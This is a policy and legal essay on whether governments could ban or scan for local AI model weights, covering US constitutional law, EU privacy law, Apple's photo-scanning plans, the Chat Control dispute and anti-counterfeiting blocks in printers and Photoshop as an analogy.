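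Weights might also be protected because of what they produce. In 1983 the Supreme Court struck down Minnesota's special tax on paper and ink, which aren't speech themselves, because it burdened newspapers. If a model's output is protected, a ban on its weights might similarly burden people who want to read that output. TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) bases protection for AI output on the public's right to receive information and on developers' editorial control. *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024), a law review article, argues the opposite and warns that protecting outputs would threaten safety laws.

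Judges have so far avoided a firm answer. In a lawsuit over the death of a 14-year-old who had used Character.AI's chatbots, a federal judge let the company rely on its users' right to receive the chatbot's words. But she would not hold at that stage that the words were speech, according to Akin's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot*. The parties settled in January 2026, so no appeal court reviewed her decision. *The Listener's First Amendment* contrasts her decision with a case in which a radio host sued OpenAI because ChatGPT had falsely called him an embezzler. The judge there applied ordinary defamation law, including its First Amendment protections, as if a publisher had written the text.

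At a September panel held by the Congressional Internet Caucus Academy (2026), Megan Iorio of the Electronic Privacy Information Center said that some, but not all, of what developers do is expressive. If courts agree, they will have to decide which restrictions on weights interfere with expression.

### How strong a reason would the government need?

If weights are speech, the government can still restrict them, but it needs better reasons. Courts apply different tests to different kinds of rule.

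| Kind of rule | What the government has to show |
|---|---|
| A rule on something other than speech (rational basis) | The rule is a reasonable way to pursue a legitimate aim |
| A rule on speech that ignores its content (intermediate scrutiny) | The rule serves an important aim and doesn't restrict much more speech than it needs to |
| A rule that depends on what the speech says (strict scrutiny) | The aim is compelling, and no less restrictive rule would achieve it |
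| A requirement to get permission before speaking (prior restraint) | Enough to overcome a strong presumption against the rule, with safeguards against abuse by officials |

A compute threshold is probably content-neutral, because a model trained with 10²⁶ operations could write about anything. A ban on models that can explain how to make a virus looks more like a rule about content. Another Lawfare article goes further and argues for applying strict scrutiny to rules aimed at language models.

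A law can survive strict scrutiny, but it is difficult. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld a law that barred Americans from giving terrorist groups training and expert advice, even on peaceful subjects. The Court did so even though it applied a demanding test, because the law depended on what people said. A government with good evidence that a model could help someone start a pandemic would have a serious argument for restricting it.

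**A release licence** would be the easiest of the three restrictions to attack if weights are speech, because it is a prior restraint. The advocacy group Encode traces the rule against prior restraints to censors' past attempts to control printing presses. American law usually punishes illegal speech after publication instead of blocking it beforehand, but punishing a developer does not retrieve weights that thousands of people have downloaded. That makes advance review easier to justify for weights than for a newspaper.

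In 1979 a federal judge accepted a similar argument and temporarily stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information, because there was no longer a secret to protect.

The details of a licence would matter a lot. The *Bernstein* panel objected to the encryption licence because officials had almost unlimited discretion and applicants had no prompt way to challenge a refusal in court. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court said states could review films before their release if the censor decided quickly and went to court to stop a film, and the court then ruled promptly. A licence for weights could follow the same pattern, with published safety tests, a deadline, and a rule that the agency must persuade a judge before it blocks a model.

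Vagle's advice to include such protections whether or not weights are speech is therefore sensible. They would take the government some time, but might save the whole system if weights turned out to be speech. The American order that led Anthropic to switch off two models in June 2026 would be a poor template. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the result "an arbitrary, post-hoc system".

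The government would have a better chance of defending a ban on hosting model weights, because *Corley* upheld a ban on putting a program online. In January 2025, the Supreme Court also upheld a law that barred app stores and hosting companies from distributing TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it, but did not penalize users. The Court assumed, without deciding, that the First Amendment applied, and used intermediate scrutiny.

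But the Court relied on the risk that TikTok would collect Americans' data for China. A Chinese model running on someone's own computer need not send any data to its developer, so the government would need another reason to ban it, such as misuse by criminals. If officials objected to the model's political answers, the ban would depend on content. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Court struck down a rule that let the post office deliver foreign communist propaganda only if the addressee asked for it, because the rule burdened the addressee's right to receive it.

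A ban on possession would raise all the same questions about content, plus a further one about what people may keep in their homes.

### What people may keep at home

In *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), the Supreme Court held that a state may not punish someone merely for having obscene material at home. Georgia police had searched Robert Stanley's house for evidence of illegal gambling and found three obscene films. The First Amendment does not protect obscenity in public, and a state can punish people for selling it, but the Court said the government had no business telling people what to read or watch at home.

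The Court made an exception in *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990) for sexual images of real children. Ohio wanted to protect the children in the pictures, who suffer again as the pictures circulate, and to destroy the market that led people to abuse children. It was not trying to control what Osborne thought. The Court found these reasons strong enough to justify a ban on possession even at home.

Law.co's *United States v. Steven Anderegg* (2026) reproduces the leading opinion on AI-generated obscene images of children who do not exist. Prosecutors say that Anderegg made such images by running the image model Stable Diffusion on his laptop. They charged him with making the images, distributing them, sending them to a minor, and possessing them. In August 2026 the Seventh Circuit upheld the dismissal of the possession charge and left the others in place.

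The government argued that such images help abusers groom children, encourage abuse, support the market for real images and make real ones harder to identify. The Supreme Court had rejected each of these arguments in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), so the appeals court considered itself bound to do the same. Two of the three judges added that they would welcome new guidance from the Supreme Court, given how realistic AI images have become. The ruling binds federal courts only in Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin.

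Prosecutors charged Anderegg over images, not for having Stable Diffusion. No court has decided whether the government may punish a person for keeping a model at home. If weights are only functional, *Stanley* does not protect their owner, because the Court said in that case that governments could still ban possession of things like narcotics, firearms and stolen goods.

If weights are speech, the owner has a much better case, but the government has another argument, based on a footnote in *Stanley*. There the Court mentioned a federal law on possessing documents that could be used to injure the United States, and said compelling reasons might justify such laws. Weights that could help someone build a biological weapon would come close to this description. The government would still have to show a direct danger, because *Free Speech Coalition* held that it cannot ban speech merely for making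 some future crime more likely. Tests in which a model greatly improved amateurs' ability to make a pathogen might be enough. A ban on all downloadable models above some size would be much harder to defend, because most of them have never helped anyone commit a serious crime.

*Stanley* also protects keeping obscene material much more than getting it. Stanford CIS (2009), a law and technology centre, describes a Fourth Circuit case about a man who received obscene drawings over the internet. The court refused to treat this like possession at home and upheld his conviction. By the same reasoning, a government might be able to prosecute people for downloading a forbidden model even if it could not prosecute them for having one. People who already had a copy would then be safe from prosecution, as they apparently would have been under Senator Hawley's import ban.

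States can give their residents more protection. Montana's Right to Compute Act of 2025 lets the state government restrict people's lawful use of their own computing equipment only for a compelling reason and with a narrowly drawn rule. A state law cannot stop Congress from imposing a national ban.

### Would compulsory scanning be an illegal search?

Even a valid ban on possessing model weights would not give the government the right to search everyone's computers for them. The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches, and police usually need a warrant based on evidence about a particular person or place.

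The Supreme Court has applied this rule strictly to digital devices. In *Riley v. California* (2014), it unanimously held that police generally need a warrant to search the phone of someone they have arrested, because a phone can reveal more than a search of the person's house. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), it held that the government needs a warrant to get a week or more of a person's location records from a phone company. The Fourth Amendment can still apply when a company holds the information. Prompts can be at least as revealing as location records, so monitoring what people ask their local models would probably require a warrant too.

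A scan that looked only for forbidden model files would be a closer case. In *Illinois v. Caballes* (2005), the Court held that letting a trained dog sniff a car during a traffic stop was not a search, because the dog could reveal only illegal drugs and nobody has a right to keep those secret. The government could argue that, for the same reason, a scan that reported only forbidden models would not be a search.

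There are two good replies. First, the argument fails if people have a right to keep the model at home, because the scanner would then reveal something legal. Second, the Court held in *United States v. Jones* (2012) that police carried out a search when they attached a GPS tracker to a suspect's car, and forcing software onto a person's laptop seems closer to that than to walking a drug-sniffing dog past a car. No court has decided whether the government could require every private computer to scan itself for forbidden files.

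Having companies do the scanning would not avoid the problem. Anderegg's case began when Meta reported images sent through its Instagram service, and police then got a warrant. Federal law requires platforms to report child abuse images they find, but does not require them to search for them. If the law required that search, or made software companies scan their customers' computers, courts would probably treat the companies as acting for the government.

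Some searches are legal without suspicion. The Wisconsin State Public Defender's *Seventh Circuit Update Part 1* (2026) describes a case in which officials at an American airport searched a man's phone when he returned from Nigeria. The court relied on a well-established exception for such searches. But in *Indianapolis v. Edmond* (2000), the Supreme Court refused to let police stop cars at random to look for drugs, because the main purpose was ordinary crime control. It added that police could almost certainly set up a suitable roadblock to stop an imminent terrorist attack. Courts would therefore be more likely to allow a brief scan for one stolen model after a specific threat than permanent scanning for a list of banned models.

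### Privacy law in Europe

The EU's Digital Services Act bars governments from imposing a general duty on internet providers, hosting companies and platforms to monitor what their users send or store. The EU's Court of Justice relied on an older version of this rule in *Scarlet Extended v. SABAM* (2011), when it refused to let a Belgian music-rights society make an internet provider filter all its customers' traffic for illegal file sharing. Barnett's idea that internet providers be asked to look for traffic resembling a training run could face the same objection.

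However, the ban protects companies that carry or store other people's information. It does not mention makers of laptops or operating systems, so its wording might not cover a duty to build a scanner into every device. The EU could also change the ban by passing another law.

The EU could not so easily change the rights to privacy and data protection in its Charter of Fundamental Rights. In *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), the Court of Justice held that these rights prevent governments from making phone and internet companies keep everyone's traffic and location data to fight crime. Governments may order this for a limited time if they face a genuine and serious threat to national security, and a court or independent body must be able to review the order. An AI-related emergency might qualify, but the exception would not support permanent monitoring of the whole population. Scanning files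 on people's own devices would also be more intrusive than recording when and where they communicated.

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court has dealt more directly with private computers. In 2008 it struck down a state law that let an intelligence agency secretly search computers over the internet. It recognised a right to the confidentiality and integrity of one's computer systems, and allowed secret searches only with a judge's approval and factual signs of a concrete danger to an interest as important as human life. A scanner on every computer would run without any such signs about the owner. Unlike the secret searches, it would be public knowledge, but no European court has yet decided whether that would be enough to make compulsory scanning for AI models lawful.

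## What can a device do: refuse, watch or report?

A rule on local AI that applied to private computers would have to work through software on them. How much anyone learns about the owner depends on whether that software refuses, records or reports, though people often call all of it scanning or surveillance.

### Restriction, monitoring and reporting

Software has to inspect something before it can enforce a rule. A pure restriction acts on the result without storing it. Monitoring keeps a record on the device, which others can see only if they get access to it. EU law will require some businesses with high-risk AI systems to keep logs of this kind. Reporting sends information to a parent, a company or an authority.

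| | Restriction | Monitoring | Reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does the software inspect? | The file or task that the rule covers | Whatever the log has to record | Files, tasks or general activity |
| Where does the decision happen? | On the device | Wherever someone reads the log | On the device, on a server or on both |
| What leaves the device? | Nothing | Nothing until someone collects the log | An alert, a copy of the material or both |
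| Who learns of it? | The user | Anyone who gets the log | The recipient, perhaps without the user knowing |
| Who can change the rule? | Whoever updates the software or its list of targets | Whoever updates the software | Whoever updates the software, the list or the server |

A restriction that keeps no record of what it inspected is not endpoint surveillance, even if it is required by law. But the last row is much the same for every design, because the company or government that can update a restriction could usually also make it keep records or send reports.

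### Apple's warnings about nude pictures

In August 2021 Apple announced three sets of child safety features at once, which may have confused the public debate. One added warnings and advice about child abuse material to its search tools. The other two would inspect pictures, and one of these would warn children about nude pictures in the Messages app. Apple (2021) explained in a security review that if a parent switched this feature on, a classifier (a program that sorts pictures into types) would run on the child's device. When it detected nudity, the device would ask the child whether to go ahead. If a child under 13 went ahead after a second warning, the device could notify the parents, but it would not send them the picture. The feature would therefore report only within the family, and Apple would learn nothing.

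Apple released the feature in December 2021 and now calls it Communication Safety. Apple now describes a passcode instead of the notification. A parent must enter it before a child under 13 can see the picture. The feature also covers gore and violence and is on by default for children, though parents can turn it off. A child who receives a nude picture can choose to report the sender. Apple then gets the picture and may pass it to the police.

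The feature has grown in five years, as critics of such systems tend to predict. It covers more content, no longer needs a parent to switch it on, and has a reporting button. But nothing goes to Apple unless the child decides to send it. Mistakes also do little harm, because a child warned about a harmless holiday photo can look at it anyway or ask a parent to unlock it.

### Apple's plan to match photos

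The other system would have looked for known child abuse images among the photos that people uploaded to iCloud Photos, Apple's online storage. Apple's *Expanded Protections for Children* (2021) and the security review describe how it would have worked:

1. Child safety organisations turn known abuse images into hashes, short numbers that serve as fingerprints. Apple's method, NeuralHash, gives a picture the same number after someone crops it slightly or makes it black and white. Apple keeps only the hashes that organisations under at least two different governments have supplied.
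2. Before uploading a photo, the phone compares it with an encrypted copy of the list. The encryption keeps the phone from learning whether the photo matches. The phone attaches an encrypted "safety voucher" containing the result and a small version of the photo.
3. Apple's servers can open the vouchers for matching photos only when an account reaches a threshold, initially 30 matches. Each match supplies one piece of a mathematical key, and too few pieces reveal nothing.
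4. The servers check the matches with a different hash, and then an Apple employee looks at them. If they show abuse, Apple closes the account and reports it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, which works with the police.

Apple tested NeuralHash on 100 million ordinary photos and got three false matches. It cautiously assumed a rate of one in a million when it set the number of matches needed to flag an account. At that rate, someone with 100,000 photos would have about a 10% chance of at least one false match, so a system that flagged accounts after a single match would wrongly flag many people. With a threshold of 30 matches, Apple estimated that the risk of wrongly flagging any given account was below one in a trillion.

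The arithmetic supports this. Even an account with five million photos would have only five false matches on average, and the chance of 30 or more would be less than one in a trillion. This calculation assumes that the errors are independent, but a burst of nearly identical photos might all match falsely. The human check was partly meant to catch unexpected failures like this.

Apple paused the plan after criticism from privacy experts and others, and dropped it in December 2022. According to AppleInsider's *Apple's plan to scan iPhone photos for child abuse material is dead*, the company said it could protect children "without companies combing through personal data". The next year the Heat Initiative, a child safety group, demanded that Apple detect abuse images in iCloud. MacRumors' *Apple Provides Further Clarity on Why It Abandoned Plan to Detect CSAM* (2023) reports that Erik Neuenschwander,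 Apple's head of user privacy, replied that scanning for one type of content could lead to bulk surveillance, as the plan's critics had argued.

### What would keep a scanner to its purpose?

In *Bugs in our Pockets* (2021), Abelson, Anderson and twelve other security researchers examined client-side scanning, in which software on a person's own device checks content before encryption or after decryption and reports what it finds. Matching software compares numbers computed from images, called hashes, without identifying what the images show. If somebody adds the hash of a protest photo to the list, the scanner will find people who have that photo. Abelson and colleagues conclude that only policy decisions would stop a government from extending the search. With a small change to the software, Apple could also have lowered the threshold of 30 matches or checked photos that people never uploaded.

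Apple had tried to prevent this. Every phone would have the same list, so nobody could secretly give one person a different version. Apple would publish a fingerprint of the whole list, let outside auditors check how it compiled the list, and refuse any request to add other material. Abelson and colleagues reply that Apple has given in to governments before. It moved its Chinese users' iCloud data to data centres under a state-owned company and removed an opposition voting app from its Russian store. They add that two allied governments, such as Russia and Belarus, could submit the same hashes.

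Apple's safeguards would have made secret misuse considerably harder, but they would have done little against a law that openly ordered Apple to look for something else.

The public would also have had trouble checking the list, because possessing the original images is illegal. This problem is smaller for AI, because a government could publish the fingerprints of banned models without revealing anything dangerous. Everyone could then see if it banned a model merely for its political answers, and people could object, although they might not be able to stop the ban.

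Abelson and colleagues say their analysis holds no matter whom the scanner notifies, even if it only warns the user. That seems too strong for a block that sends no report. A government could misuse such a block to censor what people run, which would be a serious harm, but it would not get a list of their names. People would also notice the misuse more easily, because their files would no longer open.

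### The European dispute over scanning messages

The European Commission's 2022 proposal against child sexual abuse, which opponents call Chat Control, included scanning encrypted messages. End-to-end encryption lets only the people in a conversation read it, so the scan would have to run on their devices.

The plan has since narrowed. According to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026), negotiators had provisionally agreed by June to exclude encrypted messages. A temporary law lets companies scan unencrypted messages until April 3, 2028. The company decides whether to scan, so users who object have to find another service.

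The member states and the Commission want to make voluntary scanning permanent. At least nine governments want it to cover new images and the grooming of children as well as known images. Software can't find new images or grooming by matching files, so it would have to judge what pictures and conversations mean. The European Parliament wants to limit searches to known material and specific users, with approval in advance. The Internet Watch Foundation defends matching against known images as effective and compatible with privacy.

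The exemption for encrypted messages became uncertain again in late November. *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* (Reuter, 2026) reports that a leaked proposal from Ireland, which leads the negotiations for the member states, would remove the explicit protection of encrypted messages from the rules on voluntary scanning. The German Bar Association warns that this could allow scanning on people's devices. Nearly 600 security and privacy researchers signed an open letter against indiscriminate scanning, according to *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate* (Breyer, 2026). Breyer is a former member of the European Parliament who campaigns against the plan.

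Ambassadors from the member states met on December 2, and the negotiators hope to finish on December 8. Opposition got on-device scanning removed from the plan, but a small change of wording could allow it again.

### California's age signal

California's Digital Age Assurance Act (AB 1043) requires operating systems to pass the user's age range to apps. This is a form of reporting, but it is not endpoint surveillance, because the information goes to app developers rather than the state and reveals nothing about what the user does.

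Lawmakers had trouble deciding who should have to provide even such a simple function. Apart from the difficulty with Linux, the original text seemed to make people who contributed code responsible for the age signal. As Slater explains, California's revised bill limits the duty to complete consumer products, and Colorado has taken a similar approach.

A local AI program could use the same signal to refuse some requests from children, and nobody outside the device would need to know. But the signal depends on the age someone enters when setting up the account. That may be enough to protect children whose parents set up their devices, but it would not stop an adult who wanted to misuse a model.

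### Four designs for local AI

The simplest control on local models would be to block listed weight files. When someone opened a model, the computer would calculate the file's fingerprint, compare it with the list and refuse to load a match. A common type of fingerprint takes 32 bytes, so a list of 100,000 files would take up 3.2 megabytes and easily fit on every device. Nothing about the owner's files would have to leave the computer. If the computer instead sent each fingerprint to a government server, the server could record which models everyone used, and the owner might see the same message on the screen in both cases.

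The main weakness of file matching is that it misses altered copies, because even rounding the weights changes a file's exact fingerprint. A looser comparison could catch some of them but would also flag more lawful models that resemble a banned one. Image matching has the same problem. Abelson and colleagues cite experiments in which almost invisible changes could let 99.9% of images escape detection. A scanner loose enough to catch the altered images would have flagged far too many innocent ones for people to review.

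A prompt classifier would check what the user asks, so it could work with any model. It would have to read everything the user typed, including questions about illness, divorce or debts. Ansari notes that monitoring individual queries affects privacy much more directly than monitoring training runs. The classifier could still be a pure restriction if it refused some requests and kept no record. But users can remove controls inside a model by fine-tuning it, so the classifier would have to be separate software. Users could avoid a classifier built into one program for running models by switching to another program, while one built into the operating system might have access to everything on the computer.

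A log of heavy chip use would be less intrusive, because it would record how hard and how long the graphics card worked, but no prompts. It would also be much less informative, because playing games for three hours every evening uses the card far more than asking a local model a single dangerous question. If the log showed that a card had run at full speed for months, that would suggest training, but it could also mean a long scientific calculation.

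Scher and Thiergart think it would probably be difficult, even in data centres, to tell what chips are doing from outside signs such as power consumption. Inspectors there could rerun part of the work an operator had declared and check whether the results matched. Doing the same for home computers would mean asking people to declare what they used them for and to hand over some of that work for checking.

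Any of these checks could trigger a report to an authority. An anonymous count would show how common a banned model was, but police would need a name or an address to stop anyone from using it. An official would probably have to read the flagged prompt to confirm an alarm from a prompt classifier.

All of these designs leave open how anyone would know whether the software was still running on a machine whose owner wanted to remove it.

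### False alarms on a billion computers

Apple's main protection against mistakes, a threshold of 30 matches, would not work for AI models. Apple could set that threshold because it was looking for collections of abuse images, but a person needs only one copy of a banned model, so the authorities would have to act on single matches.

Suppose a government scans a billion machines, and one in a million runs a banned model. That makes 1,000 machines to find. If the scan detects 90% of them, it produces

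1,000 × 0.9 = 900 true alarms

If it also raises one false alarm for every million clean machines, it produces

999,999,000 × 0.000001 ≈ 1,000 false alarms

More than half of the people the scan flags are therefore innocent, even though it wrongly flags only one clean machine in a million. The next table shows the results for less accurate scans.

| False alarms among clean machines | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
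|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 900 | 1,000 | 47% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 900 | 10,000 | 8% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 900 | 1 million | 0.09% |

Exact file matching could do much better than the first row, because two different files almost never have the same fingerprint by accident. Its mistakes would come mostly from wrong entries on the list, or from flagging people who have permission to study a banned model. A prompt classifier could do much worse. If 100 million people each typed 50 prompts a day into local models, a classifier that wrongly flagged one prompt in a million would raise 5,000 false alarms a day. At one error per thousand prompts, it would raise five million.

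Repeating a scan can also produce more errors. A daily scan that made new errors each time would produce about 365,000 false alarms a year, but there would still be only 1,000 banned models to find. If particular harmless files caused the errors, the scan would mostly flag the same machines again, and officials could learn to ignore those files.

The harm from a false alarm depends on what the device does next. If it only refuses to open a file, the owner loses some time and may have to complain to the software company. If it reports the owner, the police may get a warrant, take the computer and read what is on it. A thousand such searches would be few among a billion computers, so a government might accept them to prevent a catastrophe. But the government would still have to put the scanner on nearly a billion other computers, and their owners would have to trust that nobody would ever change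 the list of what it looks for.

The scan would also miss 100 of the 1,000 machines, probably including those of many would-be attackers, who have the most reason to hide a model.

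## Can a machine refuse a task without spying on its owner?

Many printers, copiers and image editors refuse to reproduce banknotes. The central banks behind the system say it does not report people who try. It has run on ordinary home and office equipment for more than twenty years, so a block on private devices can work without surveillance. But this block relies on features of banknotes that AI models mostly lack.

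### Five small circles

Before cheap scanners and inkjet printers, making a passable banknote took a printing press and a lot of skill. Digital equipment produced less than 1% of the counterfeit notes detected in the United States in 1995 and 54% in 2005, according to the National Research Council's *Is That Real?* (2006). Many of the new counterfeiters were hobbyists about 18 years old who printed a few $20 notes at a time at home or at work.

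Colour copiers were the earlier threat, and many of them came to recognise banknotes. *The EURion Constellation* (Kuhn, 2002) explains how. Kuhn, a computer scientist at Cambridge, experimented with a Xerox copier that would not copy a ten-euro note, and found that such copiers search for five circles, each a millimetre across, in a fixed arrangement. The circles are usually yellow, so they show up clearly in the blue channel of a scanned image, where a simple filter can find them. Kuhn named the pattern after the constellation Orion, which it reminded him of, and EUR, the code for the euro.

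Banknote designers often work the circles into the artwork. On one British £20 note they were the heads of musical notes, and on some American bills they are the zeros in small yellow numbers. A copier that detects the circles can refuse the job without identifying the user.

### The block in Photoshop

In May 2000 the central bank governors of the Group of Ten rich countries authorised a similar system for personal computers, according to the Bank for International Settlements' *Press release by the Chairman of the Governors* (2000). The Central Bank Counterfeit Deterrence Group developed it, and the company Digimarc wrote the detection software. The group had 27 members in 2004 and now has 36, according to its *About CBCDG*.

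Adobe put the software into Photoshop CS in October 2003. *The Convergence of Anti-Counterfeiting and Computer Security* (Murdoch and Laurie, 2004) also lists Paint Shop Pro, Hewlett-Packard's printer drivers and Canon's scanner software among the products that included it.

Adobe's *Photoshop and CDS* says that Photoshop will not open detailed images of banknotes. According to Mitchell's *Digimarc CDS Contract Extended*, when software or equipment with the block detects a protected note, it stops the job and displays a message saying that the application does not support unauthorised processing of banknote designs. The message directs the user to a website that explains each country's rules on copying money.

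The anti-counterfeiting software does not report an attempt to copy a banknote. The Bank for International Settlements' *Central banks and technology industry join to combat banknote counterfeiting* says the technology cannot track how anyone uses a computer. The Central Bank Counterfeit Deterrence Group's *CDS* adds that independent testers, whom it does not name, confirmed that the system does not affect privacy. Visiting the website reveals a user's internet address, as visiting any site does, but users don't have to visit it.

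Outsiders cannot easily check these assurances, because the code is closed. *Software Detection of Currency* (Murdoch, 2004) reports that neither Adobe nor Jasc, the maker of Paint Shop Pro, received the source code or the details of the method. Murdoch and Laurie reverse-engineered the software to learn how it recognised banknotes. They describe no reporting function, but they did not audit the software for privacy.

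Murdoch's tests showed that the software does not depend on the five circles. It ignored one picture that contained them and blocked another in which he had blanked them out. He never got it to block a picture that was not a banknote, so it seemed more inclined to let notes through than to block other pictures by mistake. Adobe said publicly that it had rejected earlier versions because they raised too many false alarms.

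Adobe had good reason to insist on this. Herley, Vora and Yang, in *Detection and Deterrence of Counterfeiting of Valuable Documents*, point out that a printer would have to check every document, although hardly any are banknotes. If a printer takes two seconds a page, a check that added just one second to each page would slow it from 30 pages a minute to 20.

Herley and colleagues, who did most of this work at Hewlett-Packard, proposed spoiling suspicious pages instead of refusing them. The printer would measure how much of the green used on dollar notes a page contained, and start to vary the shade once the page had used a fifth of what a $20 note needs. A fake note would come out with visible bands, while a photograph of a forest would look much the same, because its greens are already mixed. The printer wouldn't have to be sure a page was a banknote, because a mistake would do little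 harm.

### An agreement that Europe wanted to make law

The central banks gave the software away, and manufacturers adopted it voluntarily. Their group asked Adobe not to publicise the feature, and a Federal Reserve spokeswoman cited confidentiality agreements when she declined to say how many companies used it, according to GCN (2004). The public learned about the system only in January 2004, months after Photoshop CS went on sale. The block protected users' privacy, but the initial secrecy denied them their right to know what they were buying.

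The European Central Bank wanted to make the system compulsory. The Irish Times' *ECB wants rules to deter PC banknote forgery* reports that it was pressing for EU rules on manufacturers and importers of computer hardware and software. Murdoch and Laurie quote a proposal covering any product sold in the EU that could capture, transfer, manipulate or produce digital images for counterfeiting.

They asked where such a duty would end. It might cover the image editor GIMP, and perhaps also the programming language Perl, the core of the Linux operating system, and GCC, a tool that turns source code into working software. People can use all of these to process images or to write programs that do, though none is made for counterfeiters.

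Many open-source programs use the GPL, a licence that requires anyone who distributes the program to make its source code available, so their developers could not build in the central banks' closed code. If the central banks published the code, a counterfeiter could remove the check. Murdoch and Laurie thought this might not matter if the aim was only to prevent casual counterfeiting.

In December 2022, Mitchell still described the system as working through agreements with manufacturers. Digimarc's contract now runs to the end of 2029. The European Central Bank (2025) says the group continues to support and use such systems.

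The system also gives some evidence on whether controls on devices expand. More central banks have joined, and the restriction has spread beyond money, because the circles have appeared on cheques and property deeds, which some copiers then refuse to copy. But the central banks still describe the software as a way to block images of protected banknotes, and it has apparently not become a means of tracking users.

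### Did it reduce counterfeiting?

Counterfeit money has become rarer, but the software block may have had little to do with it. Judson (2025), in *Estimating the Volume of Counterfeit U.S. Currency in Circulation*, estimates that at most one in 40,000 notes circulating in the United States is fake, and more likely one in 80,000. The estimate for 2005 was one in 10,000. She doesn't discuss the software, but attributes the decline at least partly to notes that are harder to copy and to better public education, and says nobody can know how much each factor contributed.

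Her figures for $100 notes show when the decline happened.

| Fiscal year | Suspected fake $100 notes per million that the Federal Reserve processed |
|---|---|
| 1996 | 56.7 |
| 2000 | 41.3 |
| 2004 | 21.1 |
| 2012 | 12.3 |
| 2023 | 7.6 |

Nearly three-quarters of the decline had happened by fiscal 2004, the first year Photoshop blocked banknotes. The $100 note did not carry the five circles until the 2009 series, so copiers that detected them can't explain the early decline either.

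This is not quite a fair test, because the block was aimed mainly at people with home equipment, and most fake $100 notes come from professionals with printing presses. But people with home equipment kept counterfeiting too. According to Nextgov's *How Inkjet Printers Are Changing the Art of Counterfeit Money* (2014), inkjet and laser printers produced nearly 60% of the counterfeit money recovered in the United States in the previous year, slightly more than their share in 2005. One woman in the article admitted making up to $20,000 in fake notes over two years on a Hewlett-Packard printer, so either her printer lacked the block or the block failed to stop her.

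The European figures are also encouraging. Banks and police withdrew 444,000 fake euro notes in 2025, according to the European Central Bank's *Number of counterfeit euro banknotes remains low in 2025* (2026). The Brussels Times' *Counterfeit euro cases drop to record low, but vigilance urged by ECB* reports that this is 14 for every million genuine notes. In 2006, the National Research Council cited an estimate of 65 per million. But the figures are hard to interpret because the euro area also began introducing more secure notes in 2013.

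Home printers have become much better since 2003, so counterfeiting might have grown far more without the block, but nobody has measured this. The banknote system is good evidence that a device can refuse a task without reporting its owner, but weak evidence that such a refusal prevents much crime.

### Dots that identify the printer

Many colour laser printers and copiers also print tiny yellow dots on each page that encode information identifying the machine, so investigators may be able to trace a counterfeit note to the machine that printed it. Murdoch and Laurie describe such signatures as a way to deter crime through punishment where prevention fails, and compare them to computer system logs. But cheap inkjet printers are harder to trace, and a shop may have no record of who bought a machine for cash.

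The same copier can therefore refuse to copy a banknote and secretly mark everything else with dots. The dots don't prevent anyone from printing, but they also appear on lawful pages, including an anonymous leaflet or a document an employee leaks to a newspaper. They don't send anyone information about the owner, because investigators need the page itself to read them. Still, they can expose people whom nobody suspected of a crime when they printed the page.

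Owners are also much less likely to notice the yellow dots, which are nearly invisible. Someone who tries to open a picture of a banknote sees an error message and can complain about it. An AI program could similarly hide the computer's serial number in every image it generated. That would help the police trace deepfakes, but it would also identify whoever made a political cartoon. Lawmakers who wanted only a restriction would have to forbid such hidden marks explicitly, because the companies that installed the restriction could easily add them.

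### A mark that forgers have to copy

A central bank designs its own notes, so it can include whatever mark machines need to recognize them. Forgers can't change the design much, because a fake has to look like the real thing. But people who run a banned AI model don't need an exact copy, because one with rounded weights works almost as well.

A developer could perhaps mark a model's weights in a way that survives rounding and fine-tuning. But a developer who published a model illegally would have no reason to mark it, and the models already on people's disks have no such mark. Central banks had a milder version of this problem. When one reviewer tested Photoshop CS, it blocked the new $20 note but not the old design. New notes gradually replace old ones, whereas a model file will work just as well in ten years.

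A government could instead let computers run only models that a regulator had approved and digitally signed. Rounding a model's numbers would no longer evade the check, because an altered file would fail it. But the rule would block any model that a student or company had trained or fine-tuned, until the regulator approved it. The software would also first have to recognise that a file was a model, which is not always obvious, because a model is a very large collection of numbers.

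Dangerous uses have no mark to detect, because no authority designs the questions that people ask when they want to make a pathogen. A block on known files can copy part of the banknote system, but a block on dangerous uses would have to judge the meaning of each request.

### Software without the check

The central banks needed agreements with only a limited number of companies, and those companies gave up very little because few people choose a printer for its ability to copy money. A company that sells hardware for local AI would lose much more by blocking popular models, so a voluntary agreement would probably cover only models that almost nobody defends.

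A counterfeit banknote also passes through more than one device. Someone who edits a picture of a note in an open-source program still has to print it, and the printer's software may refuse. A language model's answer appears on the screen of the computer that produced it, so there is no second device that could block it.

Much of the software for running models at home is open source. If a government made its developers add a check, one programmer could remove it and share the result. The government could prosecute people who distributed such versions, but running a model takes only a small program that does arithmetic on the weights, and programmers in other countries could write new ones. Murdoch and Laurie's question about Perl and GCC would come up again, because a duty on every tool capable of running a model would cover most general-purpose programming tools.

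A check in a few popular applications would still affect many people, since most users install whatever is convenient. It would be cheap and would not require monitoring people who chose other software. To stop those people too, the government would need a check that owners could not remove, which trusted hardware is meant to provide.

### Lawful work that a block would stop

Few people have a lawful need to reproduce a banknote in detail, but the block can get in their way. American law allows one-sided colour copies of a note if they are less than three-quarters or more than one and a half times its size, yet Photoshop CS could refuse to open the image needed to make one. The central banks deal with such cases by supplying approved images.

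A block on a general-purpose model would stop far more lawful work, because most people download one for things like programming or translation. The harm would be small if an equally good model remained available, and much larger if the list covered every model above some level of ability. A business that depended on a listed model would also have to rebuild and test whatever used it.

A filter for dangerous requests would let people keep their models, but it would also block some legitimate users. A virologist and a terrorist may ask the same question about a virus, and a security engineer looks for the same software flaws as an attacker. The regulator could make an exception for these professionals, such as a licence that switched the filter off, much as central banks provide approved images of banknotes. But it would then need to know who they were, so the system would start to collect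 information about its users.

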